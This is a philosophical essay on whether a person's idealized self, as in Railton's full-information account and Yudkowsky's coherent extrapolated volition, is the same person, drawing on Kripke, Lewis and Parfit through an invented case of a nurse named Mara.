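# Personal identity between an actual person and their idealized self

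## The idealized self and the argument that it is someone else

An idealized self is the version of a real person that would result from a specified change, such as more information, faster thought or a better character. Philosophers describe such selves to ask what the person would want after the change. On several theories of well-being, the answer determines what is good for the actual person. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, similarly proposed that a very powerful AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In both cases, the idealized self's wishes are supposed to count because that self is still, in some sense, the person in question. If enough has changed, this may no longer be true, and it is then unclear why those wishes should count for more than those of any wise outsider.

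### Why anyone consults an idealized self

In *Internal and External Reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1981) asked what a person has reason to do when they want a gin and tonic and mistake a glass of petrol for gin. If anything that serves a desire gives a reason, the drinker has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams found this very odd. He accepted that the false belief would explain the drinking, and that drinking would be rational relative to that belief, but he denied that the drinker had a reason to drink. The same problem arises for well-being. If a person's good were whatever they wanted, the petrol would be good for the drinker. The obvious fix is to ask what the drinker would want if they knew the glass contained petrol.

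Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, traces how one correction to a person's desires leads to the next. Cathy would love a cat but doesn't want one because she wrongly thinks she is allergic. Dave is lonely and would be happier with a cat, but the idea has never occurred to him. Sometimes true beliefs are not enough. A person may believe friends who say that opera would enrich their life, but not want to go until they have heard some or had some musical education. Character can also interfere, as when someone is too impatient to appreciate being a parent. After all these corrections, the self whose desires count has full information, wide experience, an education the actual person never had and different traits. Noggle calls this figure an ideal observer and the route to it a slippery slope. He also points out that correcting character is much less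 secure than the earlier steps, because a belief is correct if it is true, but it is hard to say which traits are correct without already knowing what makes a life go well.

Williams allowed only limited idealization. He thought a fact that someone doesn't know gives them a reason now only if its relevance to their actions is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise, they have no such reason now but would have one if they knew the fact.

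David Enoch questions whether people who base value on desire are entitled to idealize those desires at all. It makes sense to put fresh batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct, and the same seems true of desires if they determine value. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information and experience show a person accurately what each option would be like, and that desires formed with this understanding have more authority. A person who has never tasted pineapple, for example, may have no desire for it and yet love it at the first bite. This seems a good reason to inform someone but a weaker reason to change their character, and the most heavily idealized selves differ from the actual person in character as well as knowledge.

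### Railton's A and A+

A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author traces the idea of an idealized self to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they foresaw all the consequences of their options. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave their own versions. Many later critics target the version in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986).

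Railton starts with an actual individual, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of his own body, psychology, circumstances and history, and of the relevant laws of nature. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer identifies what Railton calls A's objective interests. Something is good for A, in the non-moral sense, if and only if it would satisfy one of these interests.

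His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids and how quickly they would help. If he were in Lonnie's place, he would want to want the clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie.

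Railton does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because the change from A to A+ may have altered his needs. For example, A may badly need more information, which A+ has no use for. crazy88 and the co-author give the everyday example of a film-goer who would benefit from looking up the session times, though a version of the film-goer who already knew them would not want to. A+ therefore serves as an adviser to A, and Rosati, a critic of such accounts, calls them ideal advisor theories.

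An idealized self, A+, can give the actual person, A, bad advice if he thinks of A's life as a later stage of his own. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, discusses a man whose strongest desire is that his mind never decline, and who would rather die than become stupider than he had been. If A+ keeps this desire, he would want to die if he found himself in A's condition, because for him it would be a catastrophic loss of intellect. But A has lost nothing. The post's preferred solution is for A+ to suppose that he is, and always has been, in A's condition.

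It is unclear how much A+ differs from A. A+ is A with only more knowledge, mental power and skill in choosing means, which suggests that A+ keeps A's ultimate aims. Commenters under the post disagreed about this. A large amount of new knowledge could well change what someone ultimately wants, and the post's author reports that Railton said much the same when asked. In the paper, Railton observes that people's desires tend to vary with their beliefs. He suggests that a long series of limited changes might lead from A to A+, provided that their order makes no difference in the end, which he admits is a big "if". He also concedes that giving people the information may disturb the psychology whose interests one is trying to measure.

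On Railton's account, things are good for A because of facts about A, such as Lonnie's dehydration and existing tastes, and not because A+ wants them. A+ would form his wants in light of those facts. Who A+ is therefore matters less, since a good doctor could respond to many of the same facts. But it still matters somewhat, because Railton picks out the relevant facts as the ones A+ would draw on in reaching his view.

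### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky was asking what goal the builders of a superintelligent AI should give it. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. An AI would have to work out the volition from what it knew about Fred, perhaps from a complete readout of his brain state, so the idealized self in this proposal is something a machine models. The full proposal concerns humankind together. Our "coherent extrapolated volition" is what we would wish under a series of conditions, and Yudkowsky explains each of them:

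- *Knew more.* If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B.
- *Thought faster.* This also covers thinking better, including with more neurons. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, out of hatred that he does not admit to himself. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
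- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI should model how people influence one another, since nobody grows up "alone in a padded cell".
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* If the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* Agreement between people counts by its strength and clarity as well as by numbers. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one in 60%.
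- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* The AI should take into account only those desires and traits that a person would want it to take into account.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The conditions about knowledge, thought and wished-for character change each person individually and raise the question of identity most directly. Yudkowsky raises it with an example in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could write the code for a safe one. He wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the Freds who might result. He also proposes a measure, which he calls distance, of how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person.

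crazy88 and the co-author note two differences between Railton's account and Yudkowsky's proposal that bear on identity. First, Railton says what it is for something to be good for a person, so his account has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas Yudkowsky wants a method an AI could use to find out what people value, and a method can be useful even if it sometimes errs. Second, an extrapolated self is produced by a process that starts with the original person, whereas a philosopher can specify an idealized self just by listing its perfections. The extrapolated self's history therefore leads back to the original person, which may strengthen the case that it is that person.

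Writers on AI still discuss the proposal, mostly to contrast it with their own views. Like Yudkowsky, Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, prefer an idealized target to people's everyday choices, but they object that his proposal is "volitional all the way down" and requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would instead hold AI systems to external standards such as factual accuracy. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing without imposing an idealized conception of the good life, and they want users to keep the choice of goals.

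### Four versions of Mara

An invented case helps to keep the different degrees of idealization apart. Mara is a religious nurse of forty who has to choose between two treatments for an illness of her own. She has four idealized versions:

1. The first Mara knows which of the two treatments will work. Nothing else about her is different.
2. The second Mara has had ten more years of reading and reflection.
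3. The third Mara has had a thousand years of thought. She has lost her faith and remembers little of her first forty years.
4. The fourth Mara thinks in concepts that no human being can hold.

Hardly anyone would call the first Mara a stranger. If she prefers the second treatment on the list, it is natural to say that Mara herself would want it if she knew. The second Mara is roughly who Mara may become anyway by fifty, and people often defer to what they expect to think later. It is harder to see the other two as Mara, because the third might advise her to stop praying and the fourth might want something for her that nobody could explain to her.

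### What "the same person" can mean

Qualitative similarity means being alike, while numerical identity means being one and the same thing. Two new copies of a novel from one print run are qualitatively similar, but they are two books. A copy that its owner has read and annotated for thirty years is numerically identical with the book that left the shop, however much it has changed. Likewise, Mara at forty is the same individual as the infant her mother brought home, though she has little in common with that infant. If she had an identical twin who was also a religious nurse, the sisters would be far more alike than Mara and the infant, but they would still be two people.

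So the differences between Mara and the third Mara do not by themselves prove that there are two people. That also depends on what it takes for a person to persist, which philosophers disagree about. On one family of views, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and beliefs is enough, even if very little survives from one end of the chain to the other.

People also say "she is not the same person" when they have no doubt that there is only one individual. They usually mean that her values, commitments or character have changed. These make up a person's practical identity, which is what makes someone the person they take themselves to be. In *What makes me the person I am*, Oliver Black describes it as the properties someone would have to mention in a full answer to "Who am I?", where the question is about what shapes their purposes. Being a devout Catholic may be such a property, since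 it gives a person reason to go to church. A person's genetic code is unlikely to come up, even though it may be a necessary property of theirs. Black calls this "qualitative identity", which is easy to confuse with the similarity of twins or of two books. Mara's faith and her nursing are part of her practical identity, but another nurse could share both without being Mara.

Noggle makes a similar distinction. He can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi while he remained numerically the same human being. Whether or not a new person would then exist, he could not identify with the neo-Nazi, who would reject what he now cares about most. Such a change would destroy what Noggle calls a person's integrity, and he thinks integrity is what matters for well-being, whichever theory of numerical identity is right.

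### The argument

The suspicion that the idealized self is a stranger can be put as an argument with two premises:

1. A self idealized far enough is not the same person as the actual one.
2. A different person's wishes have no special standing for the actual one.

It follows that the wishes of a far-idealized self have no special standing for the actual person. That is, they have no more claim than a stranger's equally wise wishes to settle what is good for that person or what others do on their behalf. The third Mara could still give excellent advice, just as a learned physician could, but Mara would need some reason to trust her beyond the fact that she began as Mara.

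Both premises have roots in the debate over Railton. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports an objection about an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem seems to have little to do with a good life for the labourer. Shemmer also recounts Connie Rosati's observation that a person might dismiss her fully informed self's wishes because that self is "not really her". Rosati was unsure how strong this reason was. She thought that the ideal self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint answers to the concerns that made someone look for a better view. If she is right, the second premise is doubtful even where the first is true.

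In favour of the second premise, Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, illustrates her point with someone who hates chocolate and has no need to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Shemmer compares the idealized self to a neighbour. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows what John's goals are, not what is good for the neighbour. Stipulating that the idealized self is benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory was meant to explain.

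A mismatch between the desires of a person and their idealized self is weaker evidence that they are different people than it first appears. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) imagines an idealized David who loves music and wants the actual David, who may feel nothing for it at present, to go to a festival. The advice looks poor, but it would look just as poor if the two Davids were clearly the same person at different ages. Tastes differ within a single life, and a stranger may happen to share all of someone's tastes. A mismatch in desires therefore doesn't establish the difference in identity that the two-premise argument needs. The idealized self's special standing can also be doubted on grounds that do not depend on identity. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* suggests that people can choose how much authority to give to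 the attitudes of hypothetical beings, which would make the standing of an idealized self partly their choice.

The argument also works only if "the same person" has one meaning throughout. The third Mara has lost the faith that helped to make Mara who she was, so the first premise is plausible for her if it concerns practical identity. The second premise is most plausible about numerically different people, such as John and his neighbour. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the third Mara could have a new practical identity and still be numerically the same person. The next five sections test the first premise, and the two after them test the second, including what could give anyone special standing to speak for another.

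## Whether the actual person could have been the idealized self

People who speak of "my idealized self" may mean how they would be now if things had gone differently, who they would become through some process, or a model of them that somebody else runs. Each raises a different question about identity.

Mara, the nurse who has to choose between two treatments, might have read the right medical journal last year. She would then know today which treatment works. The actual Mara will never meet this better-informed Mara or turn into her. Asking whether they are the same person means asking whether Mara herself could have been this well informed. Philosophers call this a question of trans-world identity, because they call each complete way things might have gone a possible world.

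If Mara instead starts ten years of study tomorrow, whether she is the same person as the woman who finishes it is a question about identity over time.

Yudkowsky's AI would rely on a model of the idealized self. Such a model could correctly predict Mara's wishes without being Mara, or anyone at all, just as a tide table can give the right time for high water at Dover without being a sea. Whether the person it depicts is Mara depends on the earlier questions about possibility and time. The further question of whether the model itself has Mara's mind would arise only if it were detailed enough to have a mind.

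*Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter on identity in bioethics, distinguishes identity over time from identity across possibilities. An example of the first is whether a worn diary is still the same diary. An example of the second is whether a particular copy of a book could have existed if the printer had used other paper. For people, the two questions can have different answers. Mara could have grown up speaking only Portuguese, but no process that starts now could give her that childhood.

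Railton's A+ is most naturally read as a "how I would be now" self, because Railton gives A unlimited knowledge and powers of thought without saying how A would acquire them.

### A different life, the same person

Kripke (1980) argued in *Naming and Necessity* that possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". When people say that Richard Nixon might have lost the 1968 election, they are talking about Nixon himself and supposing that he lost. They don't imagine a man who resembles Nixon and then ask whether the resemblance is close enough. The only remaining question is whether Nixon could have lost. Likewise, we can suppose that Mara herself has no faith and a far better mind, and then ask whether she could have been that way. We don't have to identify her in a possible world by her qualities, in which case a woman so different would be a poor match.

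On Kripke's view, the name "Nixon" is a rigid designator, meaning that it stands for the same man whichever course of events we are describing. A description such as "the winner of the 1968 election" picks out Nixon, but would have picked out someone else if he had lost.

The properties we find most important in a person may therefore be ones they could have lacked. Aristotle might never have gone into philosophy. Hitler might have spent his whole life quietly in Linz, and he would still have been Hitler. Kripke admits to a gut feeling that the name "Hitler" implies an evil man, but he thinks this is an illusion. People who feel that Mara without her faith "would not be Mara" may be under a similar illusion, unless they mean her practical identity.

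In Kripke's view, a person could not have had a different origin. Queen Elizabeth II could have become a pauper, or been switched with another baby and never reigned, but she could not have been the daughter of Harry and Bess Truman. If the Trumans had had a girl who looked just like her and became Queen of England, that girl would have been someone else.

Kripke relied mostly on reflection for this, and he expected some of his audience to remain unconvinced. He also sketched an argument about tables. If a carpenter makes table B from one block of wood and table D from another, B and D are two tables. Two things could not have been one thing, so D would not have been B even if the carpenter had made D alone. In the book's preface, Kripke concedes that he later saw problems with this argument. One weak point is the assumption that a table made alone from the second block would have to be D.

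If Kripke is right about origins, a person's idealized self is usually still that person. Mara came from a particular egg and sperm, and more knowledge or a better character would not change that. Kripke observes that when we ask what might have happened to something, we usually suppose that history ran as it did up to some date and then went differently. We can suppose in this way that Mara gained more medical knowledge or had ten more years of reading. We can even suppose that she began to think so fast as a child that by forty she had done a thousand years of thinking and lost her faith.

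The Mara who thinks in concepts that no human being can hold is a harder case. Kripke thought that Nixon could not have been an inanimate object, and perhaps could not have been anything but human. If being human is essential to Mara too, she could have been this Mara only if a human being could have had such a mind.

With that exception, the premise that a far-idealized self is not the same person as the actual person looks false for selves of this kind, if "same person" means numerically identical.

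### The Mara who grew up cruel

Many selves besides the idealized one pass the same test. Suppose another family had taken Mara in soon after her birth and taught her to enjoy other people's pain. At forty she would be a very different woman, but she would still be Mara, just as the quiet man in Linz would still have been Hitler. If being Mara were enough to give a self special standing, the cruel Mara would have as much of it as the wise one, and her wishes would help settle what is good for the actual Mara, which I doubt anyone believes.

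A defender of idealized selves can answer that the cruel Mara was never a candidate, because nobody regards cruelty as an improvement. But she could be as well informed as anyone likes, know all of medicine, and never make a mistake in choosing means to her ends. She would still be Mara, and her advice would still be suspect, because her upbringing gave her aims that the actual Mara does not share and would hate to have. Whatever gives a self special standing must therefore include something besides identity, and the relation between that self's values and the actual person's is an obvious possibility.

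*Becoming Oneself through Failure and Resolution* (Bransen, 2012) compares people with trees. A tree might grow to nine metres, or put out just a few heavy branches facing north, and it would be the same tree either way. There is no single possibility that it ought to fulfil. Bransen thinks people are different, because some of the selves a person might become are privileged and others are wrong, but he denies that an inner blueprint determines which. The fact that Mara could have been a certain way does not determine whether that self is privileged either.

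This means that refuting the claim that the idealized self is a stranger does not yet give Mara a reason to defer to her idealized self. It does not support the claim, either.

### Counterparts

David Lewis held that nobody exists in more than one possible world. In *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968), he proposed that "Mara could have been wiser" is true if Mara has a wiser counterpart in another world. A counterpart resembles Mara in important respects, and more closely than anyone else in that world does.

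On Lewis's view, every idealized self of this kind is strictly a different individual from the actual person. This is true of the Mara who merely knows which treatment works, and also of a Mara who just caught an earlier bus this morning. A follower of Lewis therefore can't use numerical difference to dismiss only the highly idealized selves. The useful question is whether an idealized self is similar enough to the actual person to be a counterpart.

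Kripke notes that the counterpart relation, unlike identity, need not be transitive. In a series of small improvements to Mara, each self may be a counterpart of the one before, while the last is too unlike Mara to be a counterpart of hers. So even if Railton's long series of limited changes led from A to A+, it would not follow that A could have been A+.

The counterpart relation also doesn't have to run both ways. Perhaps nobody in the world of the idealized Mara, who has thought for a thousand years, is more like the actual Mara than she is. That would make her the actual Mara's counterpart. But the actual world may contain an elderly atheist philosopher who is more like the idealized Mara than the actual Mara is. In that case the actual Mara could have been the idealized Mara, but the idealized Mara could not have been the actual Mara. This might be a problem for Railton, who needs the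 idealized self, A+, to suppose himself in the place of the actual person, A.

Much depends on which respects of similarity matter, and Lewis thinks this varies with the conversation. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he considers the question of how things would have been if a stork had brought Kripke, who would then have come from no sperm and egg. Lewis thinks the question makes sense, and that whoever asks it is temporarily setting aside similarity of origin. In other conversations, origin may be what matters.

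His *Counterfactuals* (1973) takes a similar approach to "If I were you." When I give you advice in these words, I am describing a person with your predicament and my ideas. That person is your counterpart if we go by predicament and mine if we go by ideas. Similarly, an idealized adviser has Mara's illness and past, but may have an outlook closer to that of a scholar Mara has never met.

We therefore can't say whether the faithless Mara is "the same person" until we know what sort of likeness is at issue. Mara's mother, thinking of the baby she brought home, may say that she is. A friend from church may say that she isn't, and both may be right. If so, an appeal to sameness can't settle whether the idealized self has standing to speak for Mara. People who already want it to have a say can stress shared parents, body and history, and people who don't can stress differences in faith and memory.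 They would do better to argue about which of these likenesses, if any, gives a self a claim to speak for her.

### Humphrey's indifference

Kripke's best-known objection to counterpart theory concerns Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 election to Nixon. If Lewis is right, "Humphrey might have won" is about a man in another world who resembles Humphrey and wins. Kripke suggests that Humphrey probably "could not care less" about that man's success.

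Mara could say the same about a cleverer woman in another possible world. Noggle raises this worry about ideal observers. Even if the actual person has an ideal counterpart in some barely imaginable world, he finds it hard to see how that counterpart's desires could matter to her the way her own well-being does. He quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks a person may coherently reply "So what?" on hearing how an ideal observer's evaluation differs from their own.

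Lewis answered the Humphrey objection in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. He says that Humphrey himself might have won, and that his counterpart is only part of the explanation of what makes this true. Rival theories also use something other than Humphrey in their explanations. For example, if possible worlds are abstract descriptions, the explanation uses a description of Humphrey winning, which is not Humphrey either.

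Defenders of idealized selves can make a similar move. Noggle considers the reply that the ideal observer is only a vivid way of describing the preferences a person would have if she were informed in various ways. Nobody else's wishes are then involved, because it is a fact about Mara that she would choose the second treatment if she knew what it did. Noggle thinks that such a theory still makes her good depend on the desires of imaginary people quite different from her, because personality, education and outlook are a large part of who someone is.

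Lewis's reply seems right but incomplete. It explains how the possibility of winning belongs to Humphrey, but not why he should care about it. He cares because he wanted to win. Mara has many possibilities that mean nothing to her. She would have enjoyed hurting patients if she had grown up among cruel people, but this gives her no reason to hurt anyone. Her possible choice of the second treatment if she were better informed is different, presumably because she already wants to get well and the information bears on that. The further an idealized self's wishes are from anything Mara now cares about, the less this explanation helps, even if that self is undoubtedly Mara.

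### When there is no answer to what she would want

We can stipulate that we are talking about Mara, but not what she would want under some idealization, because that would defeat the purpose of asking. There has to be a fact about what she would want, and J. David Velleman doubted that there always is one. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) criticizes Richard Brandt's definition of a rational desire as one that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind.

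Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that how they represent them affects what they want. Mara might read that nine in ten patients survive a treatment, or she might watch a film about one who dies. A Mara who took in every fact at once, in every form, might avoid this problem, but her mind would have to be very different from any human mind. Velleman argued that after a large enough change, there may be no determinate answer to what "I" would want.

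Ordinary claims about what would have happened depend on a great deal staying the same. If Mara had missed her bus, she would have been late for work, because her workplace would have been just as far away and she would have walked no faster. An extreme idealization changes most of what determines a person's wishes, so what stays the same may be too little to determine what the idealized person would wish for.

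Much smaller changes can cause the same problem. Noggle says that if he became more spiritual, a life of asceticism and meditation might appeal to him, whereas if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an M.B.A. Mara could likewise have two idealized versions, each with ten more years of reading, one starting in a convent's library and the other in a teaching hospital's. Suppose that the first treatment is gentle and would leave her mind clear for prayer, while the second is harsh but would probably give her more years of nursing. The convent reader wants the actual Mara to have the gentle treatment, and the hospital reader wants her to have the harsh one. The two readers are equally well informed and differ from the actual Mara by the same amount.

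In *Counterfactuals*, Lewis held that a claim about what would have happened is true only if it holds in all the possible worlds that make the supposition true and are otherwise most like ours. In some of the worlds most like ours where Mara reads for ten more years, she wants the gentle treatment, and in others she wants the harsh one. So we can't truly say that she would want the gentle treatment or that she would want the harsh one, only that she might want either. She is the same person in both cases, since she has the same origin and the same first forty years.

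Greater changes can also make identity uncertain. Kripke allowed that it can be vague whether a thing could have lacked a certain property, and Parfit (1993) defended the view that some questions about who a person would be have no true answer. If it is unclear whether an extremely idealized being would be Mara, we can't rely on its wishes to learn what Mara would want.

A better-placed judge may not be able to break the tie between the readers, because there may be more than one version of that judge too. Noggle's ideal observer would look at each option from the point of view of every personality the person could come to have, and Noggle thinks the most sensible rule is to follow whichever preference would be strongest in that observer. But a woman who lives as a contemplative and then as a hospital scholar may end up with different preferences from one who lives those lives in the opposite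 order. Railton's proviso about the order of changes has the same problem.

Yudkowsky's proposal can handle a tie, because the AI would leave options open where the extrapolation diverges. A tie is harder to handle for a theory on which Mara's good is whatever her idealized self would want for her. A defender of such a theory could say that neither treatment is better for her. That is easy to accept for a choice between two careers, but harder to accept when one treatment would probably give her more years of life.

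## Psychological continuity through a long course of improvement

Suppose that Mara, a nurse, sets out tomorrow to become wiser. She reads and thinks for a thousand years, changing her mind a little at a time. The woman at the end has no faith and remembers almost nothing of the nurse's life. This history connects the actual person to the idealized self, and whether they are the same person depends on what a history must contain to preserve identity.

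John Locke suggested in the seventeenth century that memory joins the stages of a life, so that people did only the past things they can now remember doing. Parfit (1984) objected in *Reasons and Persons* that nobody could then forget anything they had done. He could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had certainly done so. Parfit repaired Locke's idea by counting other kinds of link besides memory and by letting the links form a chain.

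### Links and chains

Parfit's repair uses four notions:

- *Direct connection.* One such link holds between an experience and a later memory of it, and another between an intention and the act that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait that someone keeps is also a link.
- *Connectedness.* This is the holding of direct connections between two stages of a life. There may be several thousand of them or only one, so connectedness has degrees.
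- *Strong connectedness.* Two stages are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. Parfit thinks no precise definition of "enough" is plausible, and he offers half as a level that is clearly sufficient.
- *Continuity.* This is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Identity is transitive, so if Mara at forty is the same person as Mara at fifty, and Mara at fifty is the same person as Mara at sixty, then Mara at forty is the same person as Mara at sixty. Psychological connectedness is not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* illustrates this with an example from Thomas Reid. A boy steals fruit from an orchard. He becomes an officer who remembers the theft, and later a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten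 the orchard. Memory links the general to the boy only indirectly, through the officer.

According to Parfit's psychological criterion of identity, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with that past person.

### Forty-four steps

Suppose that Mara improves in steps, and that each step preserves 90% of her remaining links to the original Mara. After six steps, 53% of the original links remain, and the seventh step reduces this to 48%, less than half. After forty-four steps, under 1% remain (0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097).

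Each Mara has nine tenths of the normal number of links with the Mara one step before her, so the woman at the end is continuous with the nurse at the start, although they share almost nothing. Strong connectedness can't be identity, because it isn't transitive. The original Mara is strongly connected to the Mara of step six, who is strongly connected to the Mara of step twelve, but only 28% of the original links last until step twelve.

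This calculation treats links as countable and gives the memory of a bus ride the same weight as belief in God. It assumes that Mara starts with the normal number of links and forms new ones as fast as she loses old ones. It also assumes that lost links never return, although people who have left a church sometimes go back.

The least realistic assumption is that all links are equally fragile. People forget most of their breakfasts within a week but keep their native language for life. If a tenth of Mara's links were permanent and each step removed a tenth of the others, about 11% would remain after forty-four steps, and the figure would never fall below 10%. How much a far-idealized self shares with the actual person therefore depends a good deal on whether anything in that person would survive every improvement.

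Falling below half is also normal. Parfit says he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago, and nobody concludes from this that he is someone else.

### The right kind of cause

The arithmetic is the same whether Mara loses her faith through reading or a surgeon removes it. Parfit's requirement about causes is meant to distinguish such cases. He gives the example of a climber who falls and loses consciousness, and years later seems to remember what a companion shouted just before the fall. The companion did shout it, but the climber has this impression only because the companion described the scene afterwards, so it isn't a memory.

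Parfit distinguishes three versions of the requirement. The narrow version requires continuity to have its normal cause, which includes the survival of the person's brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause. He thinks both wider versions are better than the narrow one. If an artificial eye gave a blind person accurate visual experiences, we might refuse to call this seeing, but it would be just as good as seeing.

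The narrow version allows great changes of character that people bring about deliberately, or that come with age or as a natural response to experience. It excludes radical and unwanted changes caused by tampering with the brain. Change through ten years of reading is clearly acceptable. The case of Yudkowsky's Fred, who plans a murder out of a hatred he hopes to be rid of, is less clear. Fred would welcome the loss of his hatred, but people don't normally lose a hatred by having it deleted. An AI would therefore depict an abnormal change if it deleted the hatred from its model of Fred, and a normal one if it modelled the years and conversations through which he might outgrow it. Anyone who accepts the narrow version thus has a reason to want an extrapolation to follow a route that the person could live through.

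### Methuselah

David Lewis considered Methuselah, the biblical figure who lives for more than nine centuries. Noonan's *Personal Identity* describes him at 900 as having none of the interests, ambitions or traits he had at 24 and remembering nothing he did then, though he never changed suddenly. His life resembles Mara's thousand years, except that his changes need not be improvements.

Lewis thought that Methuselah would literally be a different person after a century and a half or so. This follows from his theory of persons, which Uzquiano sets out in *Survival and Identity*. Lewis divides a life into stages, and calls two stages R-related if they have the right psychological connectedness and continuity. For Lewis, a person is a set of stages that are all R-related to one another, not just each to the next, and no further stage could be added without breaking this condition.

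The theory has a strange result when applied to Mara's improvement. Suppose that two stages are R-related only if they share at least half of their links. There are forty-five Maras, counting the starting point. Any seven in a row are all R-related to one another, but in a row of eight, the first and last share too few links. Her history would then contain thirty-nine overlapping people, and each Mara in the middle would belong to seven of them.

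Noonan shows that, wherever one draws the line, if the same person is present from each year to the next but no single person is present from the first year to the last, then at some time two people must share one body and think the same thoughts. Lewis answered that we can count people who share their present stage as one. Campbell argues in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* that this answer does not save the theory and leads to further absurdities.

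In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replied that "He will be a different person" can simply mean that Methuselah will have changed. The claim that he will no longer be Methuselah is stronger, and Parfit thought it would require a break in continuity as well as a loss of connectedness. This seems the better view of Mara too. Lewis was right that almost nothing of the younger person is left, but we can describe this as connectedness close to zero, without supposing that several people share her body.

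However, not everything keeps its identity through a series of small changes. Noonan imagines someone turning a table into a chair very gradually. No single change seems to destroy the table, but it is hard to believe that one piece of furniture has survived the whole process. But Parfit points out that the Camberwell Beauty butterfly is one organism throughout its development from egg to caterpillar to chrysalis to butterfly. How much change a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is. People seem more like the butterfly than the table, because learning and changing one's mind are a normal part of human life. This supports the claim that Mara survives centuries of study, but gives less support to the claim that she survives changes no human being has ever undergone.

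### Greta Garbo by degrees

Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a range of possible operations on his brain and body. At the near end, scientists do nothing. A little further along, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and the person who wakes up enjoys acting and has some apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life. At the far end, they destroy Parfit's brain and body and build an exact replica of Garbo at thirty from new matter.

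Parfit is the person at the near end but not the person at the far end. If every case in between had a yes-or-no answer, then at some point changing a few more cells and one more trait would make the difference between his living and his dying. Parfit found this very hard to believe, especially as nobody could discover where that point was. Performing the operations would not reveal it, because patients can be wrong about who they are. He concluded that in the central cases "Would it be me?" is an empty question. Someone who knew how many cells and memories had changed would already know everything. Parfit (1973) had earlier said, similarly, that personal identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and has degrees in its nature.

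A similar range of operations could start with one that leaves Mara knowing which treatment works and end with one that produces a perfectly wise being, made of new matter, who shares nothing with her. No point in this range would mark the end of Mara, so there may be no exact answer to how much idealization a person can survive. A self idealized far enough could still be someone else, just as some people are bald even though baldness doesn't begin at an exact number of hairs.

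The spectrum also suggests an objection to relying on continuity. In Parfit's example, the scientists carry out only one of the cases. But suppose they worked through the whole spectrum on Parfit, making one small replacement a week. He would keep nearly all of his psychological connections from each week to the next. If continuity with any reliable cause is enough for identity, the eventual double of Greta Garbo would still be Parfit, which is hard to accept.

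Requiring normal causes would rule out the surgery case, but ordinary influences can also change a person greatly. Over several centuries, bad company might turn Mara into someone much like the cruel Mara who enjoys other people's pain, and each step could be a natural response to experience. The resulting person would be as continuous with the nurse as the wise Mara is, so continuity, like a shared origin, can't be what gives the wise Mara special standing.

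### The same end, all at once

A machine might rearrange Mara's brain overnight, giving her exactly the beliefs, traits and apparent memories that she would have had after forty-four steps. On Parfit's psychological criterion, the resulting woman would not be Mara, because over 99% of the links would have gone at once, but a woman who reached the same state gradually would be. Yet both women would give identical advice about Mara's treatment.

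Parfit notes a similar contrast for physical things. A ship that gets new planks one at a time over fifty years is still the same ship, even if none of the original wood is left. If someone destroyed it and built an exact copy, the copy would be a different ship.

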